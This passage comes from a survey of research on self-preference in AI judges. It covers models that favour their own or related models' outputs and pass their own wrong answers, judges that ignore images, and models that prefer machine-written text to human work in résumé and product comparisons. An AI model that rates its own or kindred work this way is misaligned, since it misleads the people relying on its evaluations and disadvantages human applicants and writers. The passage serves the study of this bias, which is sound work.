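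Self-preference is also unlikely to affect judgments in their task, because the draft and the edited draft are almost the same text by the same author. A judge that favors its own style therefore has no reason to reject the edit. The four models were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B, all fairly weak by current standards. The researchers chose them because stronger models break too few of these rules to study.

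### Criteria without a checkable answer

Pombal and colleagues also tested their judges on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by people, some about accuracy and others about matters such as tone. They had no program to check these criteria, so they used the majority verdict of five judges from different families as the reference. They measured how far each judge's score for a model differed from the score based on the majority verdicts, then subtracted the judge's average deviation to allow for leniency.

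By this measure, GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 extra points on a 100-point scale, and the small Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9. Either could change a model's place on a leaderboard. Only seven of the 12 judges gave themselves extra points, and Gemma 3 12B scored itself 2.1 points lower, although Pombal and colleagues describe a clear pattern of judges favoring themselves. The reference may hide some self-preference because five of the judges helped to set it. Without votes from OpenAI models, gpt-oss-120B's ratio of wrong passes rose from 1.00 to 1.26.

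Human labels avoid that circularity. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected human preferences for 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages, on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. They calculated how much more often a judge preferred a related model's responses than people did, then subtracted the same figure for six control judges from other families. For example, if people prefer a model's responses 50% of the time, a related judge 62% and the control judges 55%, the self-preference is 12 − 5 = 7 percentage points.

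Judges favored the related generator in nine of the 12 pairings, by 5.2 to 11.0 points. The table lists seven of the 12 pairings.

| Judge | Generator | Extra preference, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-4 | +11.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | +10.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +7.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude 3 Opus | +6.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3 70B | +5.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | −3.2 |
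| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4 | −7.0 |

A model judges itself in only two of the 12 pairings, and the results of those two have opposite signs. In the other ten, a model judges a relative, so the results are mainly evidence of family preference.

Length may explain the odd results for OpenAI's models. Of the five generators, GPT-4 wrote the shortest responses on average, all in English. In English, GPT-5 preferred the longer response 4.4 points less often than people did, and GPT-4o-mini preferred it 14.5 points more often. GPT-5 would therefore favor GPT-4's responses, and GPT-4o-mini would disfavor them, even if another model had written them. In the other six languages, GPT-4o-mini wrote the longest responses, so its preference for length would also lead it to favor its own.

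Length cannot explain why Claude Sonnet 4, as a judge, favored Claude 3.7 Sonnet more than people did. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's responses were among the shortest, and Claude Sonnet 4 usually preferred longer responses more often than people did. This is some of the better evidence that a judge can favor a related model for something other than length, although only one annotator chose between the responses in each pair, with another person reviewing the label.

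Spiliopoulou and colleagues also report family preference, using a regression that adjusts for human quality scores. Their approach, like that of Mikhailov and colleagues, has the advantage of not counting a judge as biased merely for agreeing with people that a related model writes well.

### How far the favor extends to relatives

A judge that is lenient with itself is often almost as lenient with its relatives. In Pombal and colleagues' programming tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a ratio of 1.71 for its own failures and 1.70 for those of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet's ratios were 1.78 and 1.62. Llama 4 Scout's were 1.17 for itself and 1.20 for Llama 4 Maverick. The corrected lifts that Awuni and colleagues found for all four of their model families also suggest that judges favor their relatives.

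Judges do not always favor models from the same developer. On HealthBench, GPT-5 scored gpt-oss-120B 1.5 points lower than expected, and gpt-oss-120B scored GPT-5 2.0 points lower. Mikhailov and colleagues found that judges from the same family agreed with one another hardly more than other judges did, except for two closely related Llama models. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.30 within families and 0.29 across them. Models with the same brand may be trained quite differently, so brand is a convenient but crude measure of how similar two models are.

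A study's estimate of self-preference also depends on how it treats a judge's relatives. Pombal and colleagues exclude them from the comparison group, while Ansari and colleagues include one sibling among each judge's seven outside judges. If the sibling also favors the judge's answer, the outside average rises and the measured self-preference shrinks, so Ansari and colleagues' estimate of 1.22 positions may miss some favoritism that the two siblings share.

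### Résumés

When employers use language models to screen job applications, self-preference could give applicants who happened to write with the employer's model an advantage over those who used a different model or none. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) tests whether a model prefers résumés it generated to otherwise equivalent ones by people or other models. The study uses 2,245 résumés from a résumé-building platform, all written by people before generative AI became common. The researchers present it as the first empirical evidence that self-preference can distort the evaluation of job candidates.

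A model that prefers its own version of a résumé to the human original might prefer any machine-written version. Only the comparison with other models' versions can isolate a preference for its own. It is also hard to ensure that the versions are equivalent, since a rewritten résumé may be clearer or make the same experience sound more impressive.

Even a small preference can matter at a cutoff. Suppose an employer shortlists the top 10% of a large pool of applicants whose scores follow a bell curve. Adding 0.2 standard deviations to one applicant's score raises their chance of making the list from 10% to 14%. If many applicants get the same bonus, the cutoff rises, and those who used another tool or wrote their own résumés lose places.

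The experiment is a simulation, so it does not show how many people have missed out on a job this way. Real employers may combine a model's score with fixed requirements, other software and a recruiter's reading. They may also use different prompts, and applicants often edit what a model writes for them. The size of the effect in actual hiring depends on all of these factors.

### Why the findings disagree

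The task alone can change whether a judge favors its own answers. Roytburg and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B was 23 points more likely to vote for its own wrong factual answers than for another model's. The same model had a $\beta$ of −0.151 on the matched general answers of Yang and colleagues, and it disfavored its own responses by 3.2 points in the human-labeled comparisons of Mikhailov and colleagues. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also had a strongly negative $\beta$ on general answers, but on code it wrongly passed its own failures almost twice as often as those of unrelated models.

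These reversals suggest that self-preference can have two causes. On a factual question or a program, a judge may repeat the mistake it made as a generator, which always favors its own output. On an open-ended request, there may be no mistake to repeat, so the judge's preferences about writing matter more, and its own output may or may not match them. Both causes can apply to medical answers, which could help explain why all eight judges in the medical study favored their own.

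The choice of quality standard matters most for open-ended answers. If GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro overrate Claude's writing, the answers they rate as equal to Claude's will actually be better. Claude will then look biased against itself for choosing them. Blind human ratings of the same pairs would settle whether this is happening.

On IFEval, Pombal and colleagues found significantly stronger self-preference when judges compared two responses than when they scored responses or checked criteria one by one. They suggest that direct comparison makes it easier for a judge to identify its own output.

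Two studies measured the effect of reasoning on self-preference differently, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned before the verdict, and that models trained to reason at length did so least often. Pombal and colleagues found that more reasoning did not lower the self-preference ratio on IFEval. When they set a reasoning level for Claude Sonnet 4.5, its ratio rose from 0.98 to about 1.6 and its accuracy rose from 84% to 92%.

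Reasoning can reduce a judge's mistakes in its own favor and still raise its self-preference ratio. Suppose it reduces the judge's rate of wrong passes from 40% to 20% for its own outputs and from 30% to 10% for other models' outputs. The ratio of the first rate to the second rises from 1.33 to 2, but the gap between them is still 10 points, so the judge's advantage on a leaderboard is about the same as before.

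## What do judges of images, captions and video carry over?

Judges that read images also tend to favor their own outputs, but the size of this bias can't be determined from the main study of captions, by Koyama and colleagues. In that study, 12 models wrote a total of 54,000 one-sentence captions of photographs. Each model then scored every caption from 0 to 100, once with ten human captions of the same photograph in the prompt and once without them. This produced 1,296,000 scores, which the researchers rescaled to between 0 and 1.

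The raw averages are hard to compare. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave its own captions an average of 0.80 and GPT-4o gave them 0.69, but GPT-4o may simply be stricter. The judges' overall averages ranged widely, with DeepSeek-VL2 at 0.819 and Molmo at 0.490. The researchers therefore standardized the score matrix twice. With $S_{jg}$ for the average score that judge $j$ gives generator $g$, the two steps are

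$$z_{jg}=\frac{S_{jg}-m_j}{s_j}, \qquad \tilde z_{jg}=\frac{z_{jg}-\bar z_g}{t_g}.$$

The first step subtracts judge $j$'s mean $m_j$ and divides by its standard deviation $s_j$, both taken over the 12 generators. This corrects for differences in how harsh the judges are and how much of the scale they use. The second step does the same for each generator across the 12 judges, with mean $\bar z_g$ and standard deviation $t_g$. This removes the advantage of a generator whose captions every judge likes. A model's self-score is the entry where it is both judge and generator. A positive self-score means the model rates its own captions higher than the 12 judges do on average.

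All 12 self-scores were positive, with and without the human captions. These are seven of them:

| Model | With human captions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 3.02 | 3.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.64 | 1.84 |
| Molmo-7B | 2.62 | 0.86 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 2.36 | 1.26 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 1.08 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.49 | 1.12 |

### What a self-score of 3 means

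These numbers are in standard deviations, so a self-score of 3.02 means that InternVL's ratings of its own captions differed from the other judges' ratings far more than those ratings differed from one another. It does not mean that InternVL gave its captions three extra points.

Suppose that after the first step, eleven judges all give a generator 0.50. The self-score is 3.32 whether the generator's own judge gives it 0.52 or 2.50, because the second step divides by a spread that comes entirely from the self-preference.

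No self-score can exceed $\sqrt{11}\approx 3.32$. The 12 entries for a generator must add up to zero, and their squares must add up to 12. If one entry is $x$, the other eleven add up to $-x$, and their squares add up to at least $x^2/11$. So $x^2+x^2/11\le 12$, which gives $x\le\sqrt{11}$. InternVL's self-score is close to this limit, so it would hardly change if InternVL's favoritism doubled.

One unusual judge can also lower another model's self-score. LLaVA-1.5 gave Qwen2.5-VL an entry of −3.25, the lowest in the whole matrix. That entry accounts for 88% of the spread in Qwen's scores, so the other entries in the row look small. When Koyama and colleagues removed LLaVA-1.5 from the study, Qwen's self-score rose from 0.49 to 0.934. It is therefore risky to conclude that Qwen or GPT-4o is fairer than Gemini, especially since adding human captions to the prompt moves Molmo from the lowest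 self-score to one of the highest.

The signs of the 12 self-scores are more trustworthy than their sizes. All 12 are positive, and if authorship didn't matter, some should have been negative. Poor judging could explain some of the positive scores, because it can look like favoritism in models that write bad captions. But it would lower the self-scores of models that write good captions, so it can't explain all 12.

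The study's examples suggest that judges favor their own captions at least partly because they repeat the same mistakes when scoring, as with the imaginary beekeeper. DeepSeek-VL2 mistook a bow for a blowgun and gave its own caption 0.940, well above its average. LLaVA-1.5 did much the same after mistaking balls of puffed rice for marshmallows. Most of the other judges scored these captions below their own averages.

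### Relatives among the caption judges

Four of the 12 models use a language model from Alibaba's Qwen series: Qwen2.5-VL, Molmo, Eagle2 and LLaVA-OneVision. Nine of the 12 scores they gave one another were positive, the second-highest count for any of the 495 possible groups of four. The four come from different developers and do not all share an image encoder, the part that turns a picture into numbers. If the pattern is real, the shared language model is a likely source. But nine out of 12 is modest evidence, and the count doesn't reflect the size of each preference.

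LLaVA-1.5 favored two successors, with entries of 1.40 for LLaVA-NeXT and 1.30 for LLaVA-OneVision. LLaVA-NeXT reuses some of LLaVA-1.5's instruction data and its connector, the part that passes information from the image encoder to the language model. LLaVA-OneVision was trained partly on image descriptions written by a larger LLaVA-NeXT model. This favoritism looks like preference leakage, but the study didn't vary the training data to test it. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 also strongly favored each other, although they have no publicly known common ancestor.

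Results from other studies of text about images are mixed. In a small check with three generators in *MM-JudgeBias*, judges tended to score their own answers higher. In *Can MLLMs Perceive and Describe Medical Image Quality Beyond Scores?* (2025), GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored models' descriptions of flaws in medical images. The three judges' scores typically differed by less than 0.05 points, and GPT-4o did not favor OpenAI's models.

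*EduIllustrate* (2026) found larger differences for illustrated lessons. Gemini 3 Pro scored its own lessons 9.2% higher than GPT-5 did, and GPT-5 scored its own 20.6% higher than Gemini did. The researchers conclude that Gemini favors itself less and use it as their main judge. With only two judges, though, GPT-5's larger figure could come from scoring all lessons more leniently. The researchers treat lessons by Kimi K2.5 as a neutral comparison, and the two judges differed by only 2.4% on these, but the gap was larger for every other generator.

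### Judges of video

The best recent evidence on video comes from *VibeVideoBench* (Diao, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Nine AI agents wrote code to produce finished videos with sound, such as lessons and animated charts, for 239 tasks. Gemini 4 Argon, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol scored the videos' visuals on a five-point scale without knowing which agent had made them. All three were also among the nine agents.

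To measure favoritism, the researchers subtracted each judge's average over all videos from its scores. They then compared its adjusted score for each agent with the average of the other two judges' adjusted scores. A positive number in this table means that the judge scored the agent's videos higher, after this adjustment, than the other two judges did on average.

| Agent | Judge: Gemini 4 Argon | Judge: Gemini 3.8 Flash | Judge: GPT-5.6 Sol |
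|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | **+0.03** | +0.01 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −0.22 | **+0.16** | +0.05 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.32 | +0.12 | **+0.20** |
| GPT-6 Astra | +0.17 | −0.23 | +0.06 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +0.21 | −0.11 | −0.10 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | −0.16 | +0.13 | +0.03 |

Flash and Sol favored their own videos by about a sixth of a point, and both 95% confidence intervals exclude zero. Argon showed no clear preference for its own. Several preferences that don't involve a judge's own videos are just as large, such as Argon's preference for Claude Opus 5.5.

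Much of the apparent self-preference comes from Argon's low scores for Sol's and Flash's videos. Dividing the figures in a row by 1.5 gives each judge's distance from the three judges' average. For Sol's videos, the distances are −0.21 for Argon, +0.08 for Flash and +0.13 for Sol. Sol therefore scored its own videos 0.35 points higher than Argon did, but only 0.05 higher than Flash did. By the same calculation, Flash scored its own videos 0.25 points higher than Argon did and 0.07 higher than Sol did.

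In addition, 70% of Flash's scores were 4s, so its scores for weak agents were bound to look generous. Its own videos had the lowest average quality of the nine, and its scores for GLM-5.3-Flash, another weak agent, were nearly as generous as those it gave itself.

People compared pairs of videos without knowing which agent had made them. They chose Sol's videos 16 percentage points less often than the judges' combined scores did, so the extra credit Sol gives itself looks undeserved. They chose Flash's videos 11 points more often, so favoring itself may bring Flash's scores closer to human opinion. The comparison is rough because people judged the whole video, including the sound.

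The favoritism had almost no effect on the ranking. When Diao and colleagues scored each agent without its own judge, only the last two agents, which had been 0.008 points apart, swapped places. Across the nine agents, the judges' average scores correlated at 0.98 with the human ranking.

Judges and people agreed on only 73% of individual pairs, however. When annotators called both videos in a pair bad, the judges still gave those videos an average score of 3.81, the same as the rest. *Each Judge Its Own Yardstick* (2026) reports that a judge's strictness is a poor predictor of its accuracy. Among 16 judges of whether videos obey physics, the stricter half and the more lenient half agreed with people about equally well.

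### When the words outweigh the picture

A model that reads images usually consists of an image encoder attached to a language model already trained on a lot of text. A judge built this way may carry over habits from text that override what is in the picture. For example, it may favor a specific, detailed answer because such answers are often better in text-only tasks, even when the details don't match the picture.

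*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which a judge compared two answers to a question about the name of a park in a photograph. One answer correctly said that the name was not visible, and the other gave a name and said it was carved on the bench. The judge chose the invented name. When the researchers asked the same model the question directly, it replied that the photograph did not show the name.

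Zou and colleagues removed the image to test how much judges use it. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that matched the human label on two benchmarks of paired answers about images.

| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge, with image | Without | VL-RewardBench, with image | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5 | 65.5 | 61.1 | 57.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9 | 64.9 | 56.3 | 53.7 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 65.3 | 62.5 | 59.5 | 55.4 |
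| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 59.0 | 60.0 | 48.8 | 46.3 |

The picture adds at most about four points, and LLaVA-1.6 did slightly better without it on one benchmark. This alone doesn't prove that the judges ignore pictures, because people preferred the more informative answer in 68% of the pairs on the first benchmark, so a judge could often choose correctly from the text.

To find the remaining 32%, the researchers had GPT-4o decide from the text alone which answer was more informative, and people agreed with its choices on more than 90% of a sample. As a judge, GPT-4o matched the human label 85.3% of the time when people preferred the more informative answer. When they preferred the other answer, it matched the label 26.3% of the time, which means it still picked the more informative answer in about 74% of those cases. On a set with equal numbers of both kinds of case, it would match the human label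 about 56% of the time.

Zou and colleagues call this informativeness bias and measure it as the gap between the two accuracies. The gap was 59.0 points for GPT-4o, 40.6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 29.5 for Phi-4-multimodal, a small model from Microsoft. Length explains part of the bias. When the researchers padded the shorter answer with repetition until the two answers differed by at most five words, the gap fell to 44.6 points for GPT-4o and 33.7 for Gemini.

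The judge's instructions may explain another part, since common judging prompts list depth and detail as criteria alongside accuracy. But the human annotators used the same criteria and still rejected these answers.

The judges can often detect errors that they otherwise overlook. GPT-4o's accuracy on the misleading pairs rose from 26.3% to 45.3% when it first corrected both answers against the picture and then compared them with the corrected version. That is still below chance, so the bias is strong.

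### Changing the picture or the question

*MM-JudgeBias* tests the same weakness with single scores. A judge first scores an answer from 1 to 10, given a question and an image. The researchers then replace the image or the question and ask for a new score. If the first score is $y$ and the second is $\hat y$, the drop is

$$\frac{\max(y-\hat y,\,0)}{y-1},$$

which is 1 if the score falls all the way to the minimum and 0 if it doesn't fall. A judge that goes from 9 to 5 gets 0.5. The table gives the average drop for three leading models of late 2025 and for all 26 models in the study.

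| Change | All models | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | 0.29 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| Unrelated image | 0.52 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.30 |
| No question | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.21 |
| Unrelated question | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Black image and no question | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.20 |

Nearly every judge detected answers that didn't match the question, which requires only reading the text, but many missed answers that didn't match the image. If GPT-5.1 gave an answer a 9 and the researchers then swapped in an unrelated image, a drop of 0.30 would leave the score between 6 and 7.

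Some of the small drops are defensible. A judge can often guess a missing question from the answer, and a judge shown a black image might reasonably give no score instead of a low one. The researchers therefore let three judges decline to score, which the judges did in 7% to 26% of cases. When they did score, they still lowered their scores very little if the question or image was missing.

These failures look like a preference for language over vision, but they may not come from pretraining. Both studies tested finished models, which may also have learned to reward detail in later training. The large differences between developers point to the training recipe as a cause. The drop for an unrelated image was only 0.34 for OpenAI's o3, a strong reasoning model, compared with 0.96 for Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro's results show that a judge can largely avoid the problem. A direct test would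 compare models built on the same language model but trained differently to use images.

### Pictures from the judge's own developer

The model that judges a generated image is usually different from the one that made it. For example, OpenAI's GPT models may judge images from its GPT-Image generators, and Google's Gemini models may judge those from its Nano Banana generators. So the argument that a judge assigns a high log-likelihood to its own text doesn't directly apply. A judge and a generator from the same company could still share training data or preferences about what a good image looks like.

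The few available comparisons show little sign of such favoritism. *VIF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether generators follow instructions that involve several reference pictures, reports average scores from two judges:

| Generator | GPT-5's score | Gemini 2.5 Flash's score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 7.55 | 7.65 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 7.49 | 7.60 |
| Nano Banana | 7.21 | 7.06 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 7.13 | 6.80 |

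Both judges scored OpenAI's pictures higher than Google's on average, Gemini by 0.70 points and GPT-5 by 0.35. If anything, each judge was slightly harder on its own company's pictures. *VIF-Bench* relies on both judges producing the same ranking, which is weaker evidence because a small bias can leave a ranking unchanged.

The same limitation applies to *MDMR-Bench* (2026), where GPT-Image-2 and two Nano Banana models took the top three places whether Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5.4 was the judge. Gemini also wrote the checklists that both judges used.

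*Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) had judges decide whether fog, rain, snow or darkness added to a picture looked real. GPT-4o accepted OpenAI's edits about as often as the average judge. Gemini accepted Google's edits less often than the average judge did, but it may have accepted every company's edits less often.

Differences in what judges detect can affect their rankings much more than whether they share a developer with the model they judge. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) compared methods for drawing scientific diagrams, one of which used OpenAI's GPT Image 2. OpenAI's own GPT-6 Astra ranked that method last, with a score of 18.3, and Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked it first, with 56.5. The diagrams often had small errors, such as arrows that led nowhere. Astra treated these as serious mistakes, while Gemini overlooked them.

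### Mistakes that image judges share

Judges from different families can also be wrong about the same pictures. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) compared two ways of getting a picture that matches a prompt. In the first, a generator draws 16 pictures and an 8-billion-parameter judge picks the best. In the second, a generator further trained with reinforcement learning draws just one. People saw a larger advantage for the second method than the judge did, because the judge approved many wrong pictures among those picked from 16.

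Idefics3-8B, a judge from another family, and Qwen3-VL-32B, a larger relative of the first judge, made the same kind of mistake. Picking the best of 16 selects pictures that the judge rates highly, including wrong ones that it overrates, and the other judges overrated the same wrong pictures. The human check revealed the problem, which adding these two judges to the panel would not have done.

Judges and people may also weigh the parts of a picture differently. Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025), in *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, collected human ratings of pairs of generated pictures on six features and overall quality. People's overall ratings were closely related to every feature except whether the picture contained the requested objects, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall ratings were strongly related to that feature. The judges were best at assessing it, perhaps because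 they can check it word by word against the prompt. They had much more trouble with distorted human bodies, which people spot easily.

The models in that study are from 2024, and only one person rated each pair. Newer judges can still rank generators well. In *GenArena* (2026), a judge's ranking of image editors correlated at 0.87 with a public leaderboard built from human votes.

### Generated pictures against photographs

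*Invisible Relevance Bias* (2023) found that models that search for images by text tend to rank generated pictures above photographs with very similar content. These models are image-text scorers like CLIP, which learns from captioned pictures to give high scores to matching images and texts. Models with different designs and training data all showed this bias, and adding generated pictures to their training made it worse.

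The way CLIP learns could help explain the result. *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (2025) argues that its score behaves roughly like

$$\frac{I(v;t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\,\bigl(I(v;t)+I(v\mid t)\bigr)}},$$

where $I(t)$ is the information in the text, $I(v;t)$ is the information that the image and text share, and $I(v\mid t)$ is whatever else is in the image. Suppose the text contains 4 units of information and the image shows all of it. With nothing else in the image, the score is 1. With 12 more units of detail, it falls to 0.5. The paper uses this to explain why CLIP underrates richly detailed generated pictures. It might also put photographs at a disadvantage, because they often include things that no caption mentions, but that is a conjecture.

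Judges may also learn other associations from pretraining data. *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026) uses text embeddings, a model's numerical representations of phrases, to score how much an image looks like a generated one. Real paintings, illustrations, screenshots and similar images scored 0.8 to 3.6 standard deviations higher than real photographs. The model may partly confuse being a painting with being generated if the generated pictures in its pretraining data are more often paintings than photographs.

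Image scorers can also acquire biases after pretraining. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) found a similar bias toward attractive faces in five reward models trained on human preferences. CLIP did not show the same pattern, although many of these reward models were built from it. The bias therefore seems to come from the preference labels, so human ratings would be a poor standard for detecting it.

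There is much less evidence on whether prompted judges prefer generated pictures to photographs. Many can tell the two apart to some degree, but they make different kinds of errors. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), Claude Fable 5 identified every generated portrait but labeled 22.7% of the real photographs as generated. Llama 4 Maverick recognized 98.5% of the real photographs but only 9.1% of the portraits made with ChatGPT-4o. The study tested whether models could tell which pictures were generated, and a model that can do this may have no preference for either kind.

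### Captions that train the generators

A judge could also influence a generator through captions. Image generators learn from captioned pictures, and language models now write many of those captions. Suppose the model that writes the captions is closely related to the one that later judges the generator's pictures, and both label every small boat a canoe. The generator will learn to draw any kind of small boat when someone asks for a canoe, and the judge will rate those pictures as correct.

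The evidence for this route is indirect. LLaVA-1.5 favors LLaVA-OneVision, which fits this route, but LLaVA-OneVision writes text about images and does not generate them. *UniCorn* (2026) describes an even shorter loop, in which a single model generates images, judges them and trains on its own judgments. Flaws the model misses when judging could persist in its images, but the study was designed to improve the model and does not measure this kind of bias.

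An experiment could isolate the effect by training two copies of one generator on the same pictures, each with captions from a different model. Both captioning models would then judge images from both generators, and people would rate the same images for comparison. If each model scored the generator trained on its own captions higher than the other model did, and people saw no difference between the generators, the captions would be the likely cause.

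## Do all models prefer machine-written work?

Most of the tests so far compare judges with one another, so they would miss a preference that every judge shares. A general preference for machine-written text is a likely example. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) looked for it in *AI–AI bias* by having five language models choose from pairs of descriptions, each with one written by a person and one by a model.

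The descriptions covered 109 products from a shopping website, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B wrote the machine versions. For products, they worked from a list of features that GPT-4 had extracted from the human description. For papers, they wrote an abstract from the full text, with a word limit because they otherwise wrote two to three times as much as the human authors. For films, they got only the title and year. Each model then saw every pair of human and machine descriptions in both orders and recommended one product, paper or film.

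The researchers also hired 13 research assistants, six for each kind of item. The assistants chose between descriptions written by humans and by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, without knowing which was which. The table shows how often the machine description was chosen, in percent.

| Item | Machine writer | Chosen by models | Chosen by people | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 89 | 36 | 53 |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 78 | 61 | 17 |
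| Films | GPT-4 | 70 | 58 | 12 |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 66 | 29 | 37 |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 60 | 49 | 11 |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 56 | 57 | −1 |

Laurito and colleagues define AI–AI bias as the gap in the last column. This gap is largest for products, where people preferred the human descriptions and the models preferred the machine ones. For papers and films described by GPT-4, people also tended to prefer the machine versions, so the models' preference may be partly justified.

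Six people are too few to measure the smaller gaps. If individual assistants' rates typically differed by 15 points, the average of six could easily be off by 12 points. An error that large could explain the gap on films, but not the one on products.

In the published letter *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, Yu (2025) suggested that the models may be responding to a style that current models favor rather than to authorship itself. Yu also pointed out that amateur writing can seem less polished even when its content is just as good, and asked for a comparison with expert human writers.

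Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, replied that sellers often hire professionals to describe products and that academics work hard on their abstracts. They accepted that style might explain the choices, but argued that good style is poor evidence of a good product and that human sellers lose out either way. They also noted that their measure already allows for quality, because it counts only the part of the models' preference that people don't share. This answer is good in principle, but it depends on the comparison with people, and both sides agreed that the study needed a larger and more varied group of them.

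### Is each model favoring its own text?

The five models could all prefer the same texts, or each could especially prefer its own. Every model judged every model's descriptions, so the results form three score matrices that can help distinguish these possibilities. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) rebuilt the matrices from the 21,828 valid choices in the public data.

Żatuchin's own-model premium is the average of the five cells in which a model judges its own text, minus the average of the other twenty. Each writer and each judge has one cell in the first group and four in the second. A writer whose text every judge favors therefore raises both averages equally, and so does a judge that favors all machine text.

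For products, the models chose their own descriptions over human ones 78.8% of the time and other models' descriptions over human ones 77.5% of the time, a difference of 1.3 percentage points. The difference was −1.0 points for papers, 5.4 points for films, and 1.9 points when all three were pooled (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 4.6). The models' shared preference for machine-written text was far larger. They chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, which is 41 to 59 percentage points more often than people did.

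Żatuchin used a permutation test to find out whether chance could explain the 0.019 premium. If models don't specially favor their own text, it makes no difference which judge we call GPT-4's "own". We can therefore keep all the figures, treat Llama's verdicts as GPT-4's own, Qwen's as Llama's, and so on, and recalculate the premium. Five judges can be matched with five writers in 120 ways (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1). In 17 of them, including the true one, the pooled premium was at least 0.019. That is about one in seven (p = 0.14), so the true matching is not unusual.

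The test needs a reasonable number of models. With two, there are only two possible matchings, so p can never be below 0.5.

Treating each choice as independent evidence would have made the premium look almost certain. A regression on the individual choices estimates it at 0.135 on a log-odds scale, about four standard errors (0.034 each) above zero. But choices in the same cell are not independent, because a quirk in how one judge responds to one writer's text affects all of them. For example, GPT-3.5 judged GPT-4's film summaries in three runs with the same prompts and chose them 54%, 66% and 70% of the time, even though each run included hundreds of choices.

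Overall, the variance between cells was four times that expected from the number of choices. Allowing for this doubles the standard error, which leaves the premium about two standard errors above zero. Films, the least consistent of the three sets, supplied more than half of the choices and so had the most influence on the regression.

Position bias also complicated individual results. Llama's choice depended on the order for 72% of its own product descriptions, compared with 26% of those by other models. This made Llama appear to disfavor its own text by 0.195, but among the choices that did not depend on order, it favored its own text by only 0.019.

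The study would have had an 80% chance of detecting a true pooled premium of 0.034 and a 97% chance of detecting one of 0.05, so it provides little evidence about smaller effects. It would very probably have detected a premium as large as the average family lift of 0.067 that Awuni and colleagues found. However, their judges compared responses from two models. When a judge compares a model's text with a human's, what models' texts have in common may matter more than how they differ.

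The same test did find a premium in an older table by Tan, Sun and colleagues (2024). Four models answered questions using two passages, one retrieved from existing text and one written by a model. The premium for a model's own passage was 0.148, the largest among the 24 possible ways of matching the models to the passages. But a passage a model writes usually agrees with the answer it would give without any passage, and that agreement may explain why the model relies on it. In the product descriptions, by contrast, the human and machine versions were based on the same facts.

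Żatuchin's result applies to five models from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin has declared a business interest, as the head of Rankfor.AI, which sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands. The question matters to such a business because a company could write one text to appeal to all models if they share a preference. The counts are public, so others can check the calculation.

### Other kinds of writing

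Models do not prefer machine-written text in every setting. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. GPT-4 wrote versions of 30 of them, and 13 models and 556 people chose whether the book's version or GPT-4's better matched each style. Without labels, the models chose GPT-4's version 49.4% of the time and people chose it 55.3% of the time. Laurito and colleagues' definition counts this gap of about six points as a bias against machine text. When 14 models each wrote versions and judged all of them, they chose the machine text 54.5% of the time, which is still close to even.

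This is the kind of expert human writing that Yu asked for. But Queneau's book is famous, and the models may have learned about it in pretraining, so the result may not apply to expert writing in general.

Labels had a much larger effect. The models chose GPT-4's versions 29.8% of the time when the labels were correct and 64.1% when the labels were swapped to credit a human. People shifted in the same direction, but by 13.7 points compared with the models' 34.3. A preference for machine authorship would have produced the opposite shift. If models do prefer unlabeled machine text, the cause is more likely to be something in the writing, as Yu suggested.

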